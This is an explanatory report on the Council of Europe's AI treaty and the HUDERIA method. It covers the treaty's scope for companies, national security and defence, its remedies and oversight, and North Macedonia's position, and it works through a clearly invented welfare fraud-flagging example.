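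- **Risk and impact assessment.** They examine how each harm could come about and judge its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability.
- **Mitigation plan.** They decide what to do, who will do it and, where appropriate, how affected people can obtain a remedy. Avoiding a harm comes first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation and, as a last resort, compensating them.

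The first element includes what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", which are about whether to use AI at all. They cover whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether there is enough good data, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. If the answers count against using AI, the project can end before anyone has spent much on it. A low-risk system can also leave the process at this stage, so that minor tools don't have to go through the full method.

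HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining scale, scope, reversibility and probability into one score. Users may choose numbers, a risk matrix or a written judgement. This suits small organisations, but it also means that an office that badly wants a system can weigh the factors in the system's favour. Records and outside participation are some protection against this.

The method is not binding, and a state can use all of it, part of it or something else. The Council of Europe's mandate for the committee now responsible for HUDERIA describes the remaining work as support for implementing the Convention, but the publication states that HUDERIA is not a means of doing so. A ministry could complete every step and still fall short of Article 16, or could comply by using a different method.

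The Council of Europe was still expanding HUDERIA in 2026. The Committee of Ministers had approved the general methodology in February 2025, and approved a set of detailed questions and examples for COBRA on 25 February 2026. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) then continued the work. It held its first plenary in April, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). The Council of Europe announced that CDNET adopted two further parts, on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities, at its second plenary on 21–23 October. Both were due by the end of the year. The Committee of Ministers approved the earlier parts three to four months after the responsible committee adopted them, so it might approve the new ones in early 2027 if they take the same route.

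An online version may come later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* reports that workshop participants discussed one. For a country with few specialists, a tool that guides officials through the questions could be more useful than further written guidance.

### An invented example: fraud checks in a welfare office

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to flag benefit claims for fraud checks. Inspectors examine every flagged claim, and a flag counts as wrong if the claim turns out to be honest. The office and all the figures are invented.

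| Claimants | Claims | Wrong flags | Wrong flags as a share of the group's claims | Share of all wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language speakers | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 57% |
| Minority-language speakers | 2,000 | 120 | 6% | 43% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% | 100% |

Minority-language speakers make a fifth of the claims but account for 43% of the errors. Their claims are three times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. An office that looked only at the overall error rate of 2.8% would miss this difference. For this reason, the Council of Europe warns in HUDERIA against relying on a single measure of accuracy and ignoring differences in error rates between groups.

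The gap could have several causes. Perhaps inspectors used to check minority neighbourhoods more often and so found more fraud there, which made the training data misleading. Or the system may mistake clumsy translations on the forms for inconsistencies. The figures cannot show which explanation is right, and on their own they do not prove unlawful discrimination, but the office still needs to explain the gap.

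The office is a public authority, so the Convention would apply to its use of the system. The duties fall on the state, which would need rules and procedures that require the office to act.

Article 16 would require the state to have a framework for assessing the system before launch. It requires testing only "where appropriate", but testing would probably be appropriate for a tool that can put a poor family's income in doubt. The office could run the system on old claims that inspectors had already checked, then compare its errors by language. It could also ask minority-language organisations how people fill in the forms. If the country had a controlled test environment of the kind Article 13 encourages, the office could try the system there, but it would have no duty to do so.

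To compare the groups, the office has to know which language each claimant speaks. That information can hint at ethnic origin, so under Article 11 the state would need safeguards for collecting and using it. Barring the office from holding such data would protect privacy in one sense, but would also make the unequal error rates much harder to find.

While the system is running, Article 8 calls for transparency and oversight suited to the risk. Claimants could learn that the office uses AI and which kinds of information it considers, although the office might withhold details that would help someone cheat. Under Article 9, it should be clear which errors the office answers for and which the supplier does. Article 7 supports having an official look at a claimant's circumstances before treating a score as a reason for suspicion. That official needs training, which falls under Article 20, because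 someone who approves every flag provides no real check.

Article 12 concerns data quality and the system's accuracy. Article 18 would require the state to take account of disabled claimants and of children whose families depend on the payments. If the office sent explanations only in the majority language, the state might also have a problem under Article 17.

After someone discovers the gap, the state would need to take measures aimed at equal treatment and at overcoming the inequality. Articles 4 and 10 both apply, because human rights law prohibits discrimination based on language. Article 16(3) also requires the state to try to ensure that the office deals with the harm adequately. Cutting the minority group's error rate from 6% to 3% would leave 60 wrong flags in that group, or 27% of the new total of 220. Cutting it to 2% would leave 40 out of 200, or 20%, which matches the group's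 share of claims. The Convention does not specify how small the gap has to be.

If the state came to regard such fraud scoring as incompatible with human rights, Article 16(4) would require it to assess whether a ban, a moratorium or some other measure was necessary. It would not have to ban the system, and could instead suspend it until the office had fixed it or allow it to continue with closer supervision. Articles 14 and 15 would govern what a wrongly flagged person could do about the error.

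Under HUDERIA, the office would also consider whether it keeps paying during a check, because the harm from a wrong flag depends on this. A delay of two days is easy to put right, but a family that has lost its home because the payments stopped may never recover fully. In answering the zero questions, the office would also compare the system with simpler alternatives, such as choosing claims at random. If fraud were equally common in both groups, random selection would place about a fifth of the needless checks on minority-language speakers. It would probably also catch less fraud per check than a good AI system, and the office would have to decide whether the difference justified the risk.

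## Does the treaty cover companies, security services and the military?

The Convention applies in full to public authorities, such as a welfare office, and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each Party chooses between applying the Convention's main chapters and taking "other appropriate measures". A Party does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, and the Convention does not cover national defence. These rules are in Article 3, which *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, 2024) called the most disputed provision of the negotiations. Ævarsdóttir, the rapporteur on the treaty for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended several of the negotiating committee's plenary meetings.

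### Public authorities and companies acting for them

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report describes a public authority as any body under public law, at any level from a municipality to a supranational organisation, or a private person who exercises official powers. A ministry, the City of Skopje and an independent regulator would all qualify.

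A company acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates a task to it or directs its work. The drafters mention contracts with public authorities, public services provided by private actors, and public procurement. The Convention would therefore still apply if a ministry paid a firm to run its fraud checks. Stoyanova connects this to the general rules of international law on when a state is responsible for private conduct, under which the public authority remains ultimately responsible.

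A company can do some work on the state's behalf and other work privately. If a bank in Skopje ran a state housing-loan scheme under contract and used AI to decide who qualifies, the Convention would apply in full to that scheme but not to the bank's ordinary consumer loans. Other cases would be harder, such as a private clinic that uses the same diagnostic software for publicly insured and paying patients. Stoyanova notes that the Convention and the explanatory report use several different expressions for acting on the state's behalf, and that lawyers disagree about what counts as a public power.

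### The choice each Party makes about other companies

Under Article 3(1)(b), each Party must "address risks and impacts" arising from the AI activities of companies acting on their own behalf, in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose. In its private-sector declaration, the Party states whether it will apply Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to companies or take other appropriate measures. Those chapters contain nearly all the duties on human rights, equality, risk management and remedies.

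The duty to address the risks is binding in both cases. According to the explanatory report, a Party must adopt or maintain measures, and acknowledging the risks is not enough. As with the Convention's other duties, this need not mean new legislation, and for this duty the drafters accept even voluntary measures. A government could therefore rely partly on a code of conduct that companies had written for themselves.

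Stoyanova finds it hard to tell the two choices apart. A Party that applies the chapters also has wide freedom in how it carries them out. The choice still matters because the chapters list specific duties, and anyone can check a government's actions against them. A government that promises other measures has to meet only the Convention's broad purpose, so it is much harder to show that it has fallen short.

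A Party may amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected that Parties that had not applied the chapters to companies would develop their approach as their regulation of business evolved. But the article does not limit amendments to improvements, so a later government could also withdraw a promise to apply the chapters.

### The three declarations on record

By 23 October 2026 only three of the 21 signatories had made a private-sector declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

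When Norway signed on 5 September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It made no exceptions and did not name any law through which it would do this.

The EU submitted its declaration when it ratified. It too will apply the chapters to companies, but only to those that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act, and added that other EU law may contribute.

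Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed on 15 May 2025. Its declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no specific measures. According to the explanatory report, declarations are required for legal certainty and transparency. Ukraine's declaration complies with the article, but a Ukrainian bank could not learn from it what rules to expect.

The other 18 signatories, including North Macedonia, the United States and the United Kingdom, had made none. North Macedonia has until ratification to choose.

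### What the choice would mean for a bank or an employer in Skopje

Whichever declaration North Macedonia made, the Convention would bind only the state, and a private company's duties would come from Macedonian law. The declaration determines how much the state must cover through that law or other measures.

The explanatory report lists creditworthiness decisions and staff recruitment among the uses of AI that can affect human rights. A government could therefore hardly argue that there is no risk when a bank uses AI to score loan applicants or an employer uses it to rank job applications.

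| | North Macedonia applies Chapters II to VI | North Macedonia takes other measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the state needs | Measures for the duties in those chapters, stricter where the risk is higher | Measures that deal with the risks in line with the Convention's purpose |
| The bank | Rules or supervision covering risk assessment, records, unequal treatment and ways to contest a refusal | Possibly only guidance from a supervisor or a code written by the banks, alongside existing law |
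| The employer | The same, with attention to applicants with disabilities and, where appropriate, testing before first use | Possibly only guidance for employers, alongside existing law |

Suppose the bank refuses a loan because of a low score. If the state had applied the chapters, it would need measures that gave the applicant a realistic way to contest a decision that seriously affected her rights. If it had instead chosen other measures and only published guidance recommending that banks explain their scores, the bank could ignore it. The applicant would then have only her rights under existing Macedonian law, such as protection against discrimination. The state might still be in breach of the treaty if the guidance plainly had no effect, because it would not have addressed the risk.

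The rules for the employer would depend largely on how the state graded the risks. A system that discards applications before anyone reads them calls for stricter rules than one that drafts the job advertisement. Ævarsdóttir notes that the Parliamentary Assembly recommended in 2020 that states always treat AI used for recruitment as high-risk. The Convention itself has no such category.

Applying the chapters need not place a large new burden on either company, because suitable existing laws would count. A strict national law on AI would qualify as one of the other measures, so choosing that option could still give strong protection. But a company would learn more about its future obligations from a declaration like Norway's than from one like Ukraine's.

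### How the rule on companies became weaker

The first published drafts treated companies the same way as the state. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January, applied to activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It defined AI providers and users in terms that included companies, and its table of contents listed an article on their obligations. A separate article covered AI in essential goods and services, including finance and employment, and the draft's scope would have included both a bank and an employer in Skopje.

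Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained neither the definitions nor the phrase about public and private actors. Stoyanova identifies this as the point where direct regulation of companies disappeared. But the July draft applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not a public authority ran it.

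Open disagreement appears in the draft that the Council of Europe published on 18 December 2023, which set out three options:

- **Option A** kept the general wording of July. Ævarsdóttir supported it because it did not exclude companies.
- **Option B** applied the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each Party would take "appropriate steps" to realise the Convention.
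- **Option C** covered everyone in principle, but Parties would only have to take steps to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

Ævarsdóttir reports that new proposals for an opt-out appeared before the last negotiating session in March 2024. The Convention would have applied to companies by default, but a state could have excluded them by declaration. One version set strict conditions for doing so and still required the state to address the risks. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this as second best. If the negotiators had adopted it, North Macedonia's silence on signing would have suggested full coverage of companies, but under the final text the question remains open.

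The drafting group produced the final compromise at the very end, and Ævarsdóttir, who could not attend its meetings, complains that the plenary had no time to analyse it meaningfully. The official record, the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), states that the committee examined, discussed and approved the drafting group's revised text, but gives no detail of the discussion. It also notes that the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions voiced concerns about both the text's content and how the committee had examined it.

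Because the negotiations were confidential, accounts of each party's position are second-hand. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* reported that the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan favoured an opt-in, under which a state could leave private businesses outside certain rules. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a dispute in which the European Commission insisted on including companies, against Canada, Japan and the United States. Swissinfo noted that states outside the Council of Europe had a say in the talks but no vote. They probably had influence because others wanted them to join, since a treaty without the United States would cover the home governments of few of the largest AI companies.

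In return, the supporters of full coverage got a requirement that each Party report on what it does about companies as well as about its own authorities. Ævarsdóttir describes this requirement as part of the compromise.

### National security

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. According to the explanatory report, the exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, whatever type of organisation carries it out. A private contractor's use of AI to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence agency could be exempt, while the agency's own use of AI to choose a cleaning company probably would not be.

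The Convention covers ordinary policing, including the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes and threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems when people use them for purposes other than national security. The Convention would apply if police in Skopje used facial recognition to find a burglar, but the state could exclude a security service's use of the same software to follow a suspected foreign spy.

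Some cases fall between these two, such as identifying people at a protest outside parliament. The Convention does not define national security. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated decisions, warned that states could use the term to cover facial recognition in public places, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. Ævarsdóttir adds that the exemption, unlike the rule on companies, has no reporting duty, so other Parties might never learn how broadly a government had interpreted it.

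Article 3(2) states an understanding that exempt activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. According to the drafters, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Where the state's existing obligations require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These conditions already bind North Macedonia under the European Convention on Human Rights. If it used the exemption, its security services would not have to follow the AI convention's procedures for assessing, testing and documenting a system, but existing legal limits on surveillance would still apply.

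The wording of the conditions changed late in the talks. One proposal in the December 2023 draft exempted activities protecting "essential" national security interests "if" the state conducted them lawfully. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". A state that violated human rights would have found it difficult to claim the exemption under the December wording. It is less clear whether the state would lose the exemption under the final wording, although it would still have broken its other obligations.

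### National defence

Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the Convention, without conditions, and gives the Party no choice about whether the Convention applies. The wording comes from the Statute of the Council of Europe, the founding treaty, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. An AI system that selected targets for North Macedonia's army would therefore be outside the Convention, even if the government declared support for all of the Convention's principles.

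The explanatory report states that other international law still covers military AI. Ævarsdóttir uses this to argue against the exclusion. Because the European Convention on Human Rights can apply to military activities despite the wording of the Statute, she argues, the Statute did not force the negotiators to leave defence out. But she also reports that in 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly considered the meeting of states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the right place to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. This gives some support to leaving weapons to specialists, but less to excluding all other military uses of AI.

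The exclusion was not a late concession. The January 2023 draft, which covered companies fully, already excluded AI systems used for national defence.

### Research on systems not yet in use

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. The exclusion does not apply if testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

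A university laboratory in Skopje that trained a medical system on invented patient records would normally be outside the Convention. If the laboratory then let the system influence the treatment of real patients in a trial, the Convention would cover the trial, even though the system was not yet on sale. In either case, researchers would have to follow human rights law, national law and recognised ethical standards, according to the explanatory report.

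Once a system becomes available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the Convention too. A developer therefore could not defend a discriminatory system by arguing that the flaw arose during exempt research. The defence exclusion has no such limit, so it is considerably broader than the research exclusion.

### The objections and the replies

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion of 18 April, criticised the draft for letting each Party decide for itself how to treat companies. It said this made the obligations hard to predict and conflicted with the principle that states must protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. Because companies develop and operate many AI systems, the Assembly called this treatment of companies a "significant loophole". It urged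 every member state, including North Macedonia, to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when ratifying.

The Parliamentary Assembly proposed deleting the separate exclusion for defence and allowing a Party to restrict the Convention only where this was necessary to protect national security or defence. "Necessary" would have been a much stricter test than the draft's "related to". The Committee of Ministers did not take up the proposal. Article 3 of the treaty it adopted in May matches the text it had sent for comment, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), apart from minor changes of wording.

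In March, while the talks were still going on, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2024), argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the Committee of Ministers' request for an instrument covering all sectors. The final text partly meets this objection by imposing a duty concerning companies. It does not resolve the supervisor's other two complaints, that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently and that the treaty banned no uses of AI. As a model for a ban, the EDPS cited the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has a protocol prohibiting human cloning.

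More than 90 civil society organisations and a number of academics signed a letter to the negotiators that month. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024) warned that leaving companies out would give them a "blank check", and rejected a blanket exemption for security and defence. After the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) called on signatories to apply it to the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

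One argument for flexibility is that it brings in more countries. Ævarsdóttir partly accepts this, despite her criticism. She argues that because AI crosses borders, a treaty open to countries with different legal traditions offers something a stricter European one would not. She cites the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and data protection as precedents. The United States, Canada and Japan did sign, though none of them had ratified by October 2026. Wider membership also probably did not require this compromise. Critics had written to the US Secretary of State that a country with legal difficulties could seek an exception without lowering the standard for everyone else. The opt-out would have worked in much the same way.

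Defenders can also point to states' existing duties. Article 3(1)(b) bars a Party from using its approach to companies to limit its international human rights obligations, and Article 21 protects existing rights more generally. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, said in the ITU's *AI Governance Day* that the treaty was meant to apply existing protections to AI. This argument is fairly strong for people in North Macedonia, who can ultimately complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but weaker for people in the United States or Japan, which are outside that court's system.

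The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations, which represents civil society within the Council of Europe, drew the opposite conclusion from Schneider's premise. It argued that if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI, and those rights already apply to security services, there is no good reason to exempt them. Without the exemption, states could still have restricted the Convention where the law allowed it and the restriction was necessary and proportionate. The exemption also removes procedures for finding risks before they cause harm, which existing law does little to replace.

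Article 22 lets every Party give people more protection than the Convention requires. North Macedonia could apply the chapters to all companies and pass a law requiring its security services to assess the risks of their AI systems. It could do both without the treaty, so Article 22 helps only where a government already wants to go further.

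## Who would check compliance, and what could a harmed person do?

A person in North Macedonia whose rights an AI system had violated would have to complain at home, under Macedonian law. Once North Macedonia became a Party, the Convention would require it to make such complaints possible and to have at least one independent body oversee compliance. Internationally, only a conference of government representatives would follow up. The Convention creates no court and no fines, and it gives nobody a right to complain to Strasbourg that a state has broken it.

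### Remedies and safeguards

Article 14 of the treaty text, as published by the Council of Europe (2024), requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI activities. According to the explanatory report, an effective remedy is one that can directly put the situation right. The state must support this with three measures:

- Those responsible for systems that could significantly affect human rights document the relevant information and give it to the bodies authorised to see it. They also give it to the people affected, "where appropriate and applicable".
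- The information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself.
- People have an effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities.

The drafters emphasised information because AI systems are often opaque, and the organisations that run them know far more about them than the people affected do.

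Article 15(1) adds that people must have effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects their rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the example of human oversight, in which a person reviews the decision before or after it takes effect. The reviewer needs the training and authority to do this properly. Under Article 15(2), the state must also seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are interacting with a machine. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice. The drafters did not intend the rule to cover police operations that a notice would defeat, or cases where the use of AI is obvious.

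Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a Party's international obligations. This limit has little effect on people in North Macedonia, because Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already entitles them to an effective remedy before a national authority. The limit matters more in countries with fewer such obligations.

The words "significantly" and "substantially" are more of a problem. Each Party decides what they mean, consistently with human rights law, and a system without a significant effect falls outside the new duties on records and safeguards. Stoyanova objects that this creates two tiers of harm, normal and significant, whereas human rights law generally requires a remedy for both. Article 21 partly addresses this by preserving existing rights, including the right to a remedy for a minor violation. But a person with a minor complaint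 might have to pursue it without the information Article 14 would have provided.

Earlier drafts of the convention gave individuals specific rights. Stoyanova traces how the negotiators replaced these with duties on the state, mostly in the draft of July 2023.

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A right of access to them | Information for affected people "where appropriate and applicable" |
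| Human review | A right to it | No mention, though the explanatory report gives it as an example of a safeguard |
| Dealing with a machine | A right to know | The state seeks to ensure notice, as appropriate |
| National oversight | Supervisory authorities, whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system | "Effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance |

### One claimant's complaint

Suppose one of the 120 minority-language speakers whom the invented welfare office wrongly flagged is a mother of two, and the office stops her payments while it checks for fraud. Suppose also that North Macedonia has become a Party to the convention and has passed a law that copies Articles 14 and 15 without adding anything.

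She first has to find out that AI was involved. The office's letter says only that someone is checking her claim. Article 15(2) covers people who interact with an AI system, but she only filled in a form. Article 14 leaves the state to judge when it is appropriate to tell her. Stoyanova criticises the treaty for containing no straightforward duty to tell people that an authority has used a system on them, since people who don't know can't challenge it. A Macedonian law could close this gap with one sentence requiring the office to mention the system in its letters.

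If she does find out, the office may argue that the duties don't apply. It would struggle to call the loss of a family's income insignificant. Whether the system "substantially informed" the decision is less clear. If the office stops payments on every flagged claim, the flag in effect determines the outcome. If an inspector reads the file before stopping the payments, the office could say that the flag only selected the claim for review.

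Next she needs to know why the system flagged her. A list of factors might show that it treated two spellings of her street name as an inconsistency, which she could clear up with one document. To argue discrimination, she would also need error rates, which the list would not include. The system wrongly flags 6% of minority-language claims and only 2% of the others, but only someone with the records of all 10,000 claims could calculate this. The duty to give records to authorised bodies may therefore help her more than anything the office sends her directly.

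Her complaint could go to an appeals unit, an oversight body or another authority named in national law. For the remedy to be effective in the drafters' sense, the procedure must be able to restore her payments, so an official with no power to overrule the flag would not be enough. A successful complaint would settle only her case, not those of the other 119 people. The drafters mention that public-interest organisations might also complain, if national law allows it. Such an organisation could challenge the use of the system as a whole.

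If the authority rejected her complaint, she could go to the Macedonian courts and, after exhausting domestic remedies, to the European Court of Human Rights. There she would have to argue that the state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, for example its prohibition of discrimination. She could not ask that court to rule on a breach of the AI convention.

### Oversight at home

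Article 26, one of the firmer articles, requires every Party to have one or more effective bodies to check that it complies with the Convention. The Party must ensure that these bodies work independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If there are several, the Party must help them cooperate where practicable.

A state does not have to create a new authority, because it can give the task to existing bodies or change their functions. The drafters expect each Party to review the bodies it already has, and several in North Macedonia are candidates. The drafters also accept an oversight unit inside a government body that supervises AI, provided that it keeps "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. In the welfare example, a unit that reported to the minister who had bought the system would probably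 not meet this condition. Stoyanova notes that the explanatory report mentions no such distance from companies, although companies can influence the technical standards by which an overseer would judge their products.

The article does not specify which powers are "necessary". The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention is much more precise. As Stoyanova points out, supervisory authorities under that treaty can issue decisions on violations, take part in legal proceedings and impose administrative penalties. The AI convention lists none of these powers, and it does not connect the oversight body to the remedies in Articles 14 and 15. A state could designate a body that reviewed ministries' AI systems once a year and never handled a complaint. A body that could not see a system's records or test results would be harder to defend, because it could oversee little without them.

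The bodies oversee the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so they will mostly judge an office's conduct by national rules. If the Assembly passed vague rules, even a well-funded and independent body would have few clear requirements to check the office against.

### Follow-up between governments

Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives. It would discuss problems in applying the Convention, exchange information, consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations would not be binding, but the drafters expect Parties to take them into account in good faith. For instance, a recommendation on what "significantly" means could make it awkward for a government to adopt a much narrower reading.

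The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference whenever necessary rather than on a fixed timetable, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Conference has twelve months from the Convention's entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure. It must adopt them by consensus, so a single government could delay them by continuing to object.

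Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in public authorities and in companies. If the Convention entered into force on 1 July 2027 with North Macedonia among its first Parties, the rules of procedure would be due by mid-2028 and the first Macedonian report by mid-2029. The drafters encourage Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified to share information, so North Macedonia could take part informally before it ratifies.

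The article does not require states to publish their reports, nor does it require any independent check of them. The Conference decides on the format and process, and it could fill part of this gap by publishing the reports or inviting comments from civil society. It can already hold public hearings and propose ways of bringing in experts. But the Convention has no standing committee of independent experts, unlike the Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities, whose Advisory Committee publishes opinions on individual countries. The European Court of Human Rights has cited those opinions.

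Disputes are also left to governments. Under Article 29, Parties that disagree about the Convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference if both agree. Another government is unlikely to start a dispute with North Macedonia over a welfare claim, and the claimant cannot start one herself. The nearest thing to a penalty is in Article 23(8), but breaking the AI convention alone would not trigger it. That provision allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles.

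The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had asked for an AI treaty with "mechanisms to ensure its implementation". The Conference and the reports are such mechanisms, but they depend on governments being willing to criticise one another. They are too slow and distant to help a harmed person directly. They are more likely to be useful because a ministry would have to write down every few years what it had done, and campaigners at home could compare that with what people experienced.

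### The European Court of Human Rights

The AI convention might still influence rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, which often looks at other treaties to work out what the human rights convention requires. The legal basis is Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires treaty interpretation to take account of other relevant rules of international law. In a 2019 report, a Council of Europe steering committee summarised the court's position that judges cannot interpret the human rights convention "in a vacuum" and should read it in harmony with other international law as far as possible.

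The European Court of Human Rights has long and frequently cited Council of Europe treaties. *The use of Council of Europe treaties in the case-law* (2011), a survey by the court's own researchers, found references to 56 of them in judgments and decisions up to June 2011. That number overstates the treaties' influence, because it includes those that only the parties or a dissenting judge had mentioned. In many cases the court only listed a treaty as background. Glas (2017), in *The European Court of Human Rights' Use of Non-Binding and Standard-Setting … Documents*, similarly found that in a sample of 795 judgments the court often listed international materials but only sometimes used them to decide whether there was a violation.

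In several cases, though, an outside text shaped the court's reasoning. In *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the court relied on references to the rule of law in the Council of Europe's Statute to conclude that the right to a fair trial includes access to a court in civil matters. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), it held that collective bargaining had become an essential part of the right to form and join trade unions. According to ECHR Blog's *Clarification of Trade Union Rights* (2008), the judges departed from the court's earlier case law and referred to developments in international law and within European states.

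The European Court of Human Rights can draw on a treaty that is not in force. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a fatal explosion at a rubbish dump, the texts it drew on included a 1993 Council of Europe convention on liability for dangerous activities. In 2011 that convention had nine signatures and no ratifications. The court could in principle use the AI convention in a similar way in a case against North Macedonia, even before the country's parliament had voted on it.

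The closest comparison is the framework convention on national minorities, which the European Court of Human Rights has cited in cases with opposite outcomes. In *Muñoz Díaz v. Spain* (2009), Spain had refused a Roma woman a survivor's pension because it did not recognise her Roma marriage. The court ruled for her, citing the minorities convention as evidence of an emerging consensus that minorities have special needs. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the court cited the same consensus but found it too general to settle the case, and ruled against a Gypsy family living in caravans on their own land.

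Both outcomes are possible for AI. Nearly all Council of Europe members either have signed the Convention or belong to the EU, which has ratified it. A claimant could cite this as evidence that European states now expect authorities to test AI systems, keep records and explain decisions. The government could answer, as in *Chapman*, that states agreed only on general aims and left each state to decide the rest. It could also point to every "where appropriate" in the text, or even argue that the treaty adds nothing to the rights people already have.

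This last argument has some force, because the drafters did not mean to create new rights and repeatedly refer back to existing human rights law. A judge who consulted the convention on what those rights require would often find a reference to the same rights. Its more specific provisions, such as the duty to provide enough information to contest a decision, would be more useful.

*When the European Court of Human Rights*, an article on the court's use of outside texts, reports that critics accuse the court of "cherry-picking" texts that support the result it wants. They object most strongly when the court relies on treaties that states have not ratified, since those states never agreed to be bound by them. Ratification by North Macedonia and others would weaken that objection.

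So far, it is only a prediction that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg will use the AI convention. Stoyanova cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who expects the convention to serve as an aid to interpretation there, and she argues that the convention's principles could help human rights law develop. She suggests that dignity and autonomy could, in some situations, support a right not to be subject to an AI-generated decision. But when she wrote in 2025, the court had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. The nearest cases concerned mass surveillance and Russia's use of facial recognition.

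A national court has already gone further without the treaty. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that searched linked government records for signs of welfare fraud. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. A Macedonian judge could reason similarly today. The wrongly flagged mother would probably do best to build her case on the human rights convention and cite the AI convention in support.

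## What AI rules does North Macedonia have, and what would have to change?

North Macedonia has no law specifically on AI. Its laws on personal data, discrimination, administrative decisions and public information already cover some of what the Convention would require. But none of them specifically requires public offices to assess, test and monitor AI systems, and no authority is known to be responsible for overseeing AI as a whole. In late 2026 the government was preparing a first national AI strategy, which may lead to a law on the use of AI.

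### What public bodies use now

The State Audit Office, which checks how public bodies spend money and perform, has given the fullest account. It concluded in June 2025 that the public sector was not ready to use AI because it lacked a strategy, a legal framework, action plans, a development budget, adequate equipment and enough trained people. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European association of national audit offices, contains the office's summary in English. Twelve national audit offices took part in the project, using a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics.

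The Macedonian auditors examined strategy, law, digital infrastructure, staff and data protection. Auditor General Maksim Acevski said they had analysed the institutions relevant to developing and introducing AI, according to MIA's *Andonovski* (2026), but the summary does not list these institutions. Six universities and other higher education institutions also answered questions. The auditors found no public register of AI projects, so people outside government cannot easily count the systems in use.

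The finding that has attracted the most attention is that the public sector uses none of the 48 projects with AI elements that the Fund for Innovation and Technological Development, a state fund, supported between 2018 and 2023. The projects cost €6,110,044 in total, an average of about €127,000 each. The opening of the State Audit Office's August 2025 press release dates the projects from 2012, but the release's main text and the audit summary both give 2018.

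CEE Legal Matters, a publication for lawyers in the region, notes that the fund subsidises startups. That makes the number less bad than it sounds. The most common areas were marketing, e-commerce, medicine, agriculture and IT, and only one of the 48 projects was in the public-sector category, so many of the others were probably never meant for a ministry. The auditors' criticism is still partly fair, because without a register or much publicity, an office that could have used one of these products had no easy way to find it.

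The government's first attempt at using AI was ADA, a digital assistant launched in 2023 to answer questions about investing in the country. It cost €150,000 and no longer works, partly because the government did not renew the contract with the company that built and maintained it.

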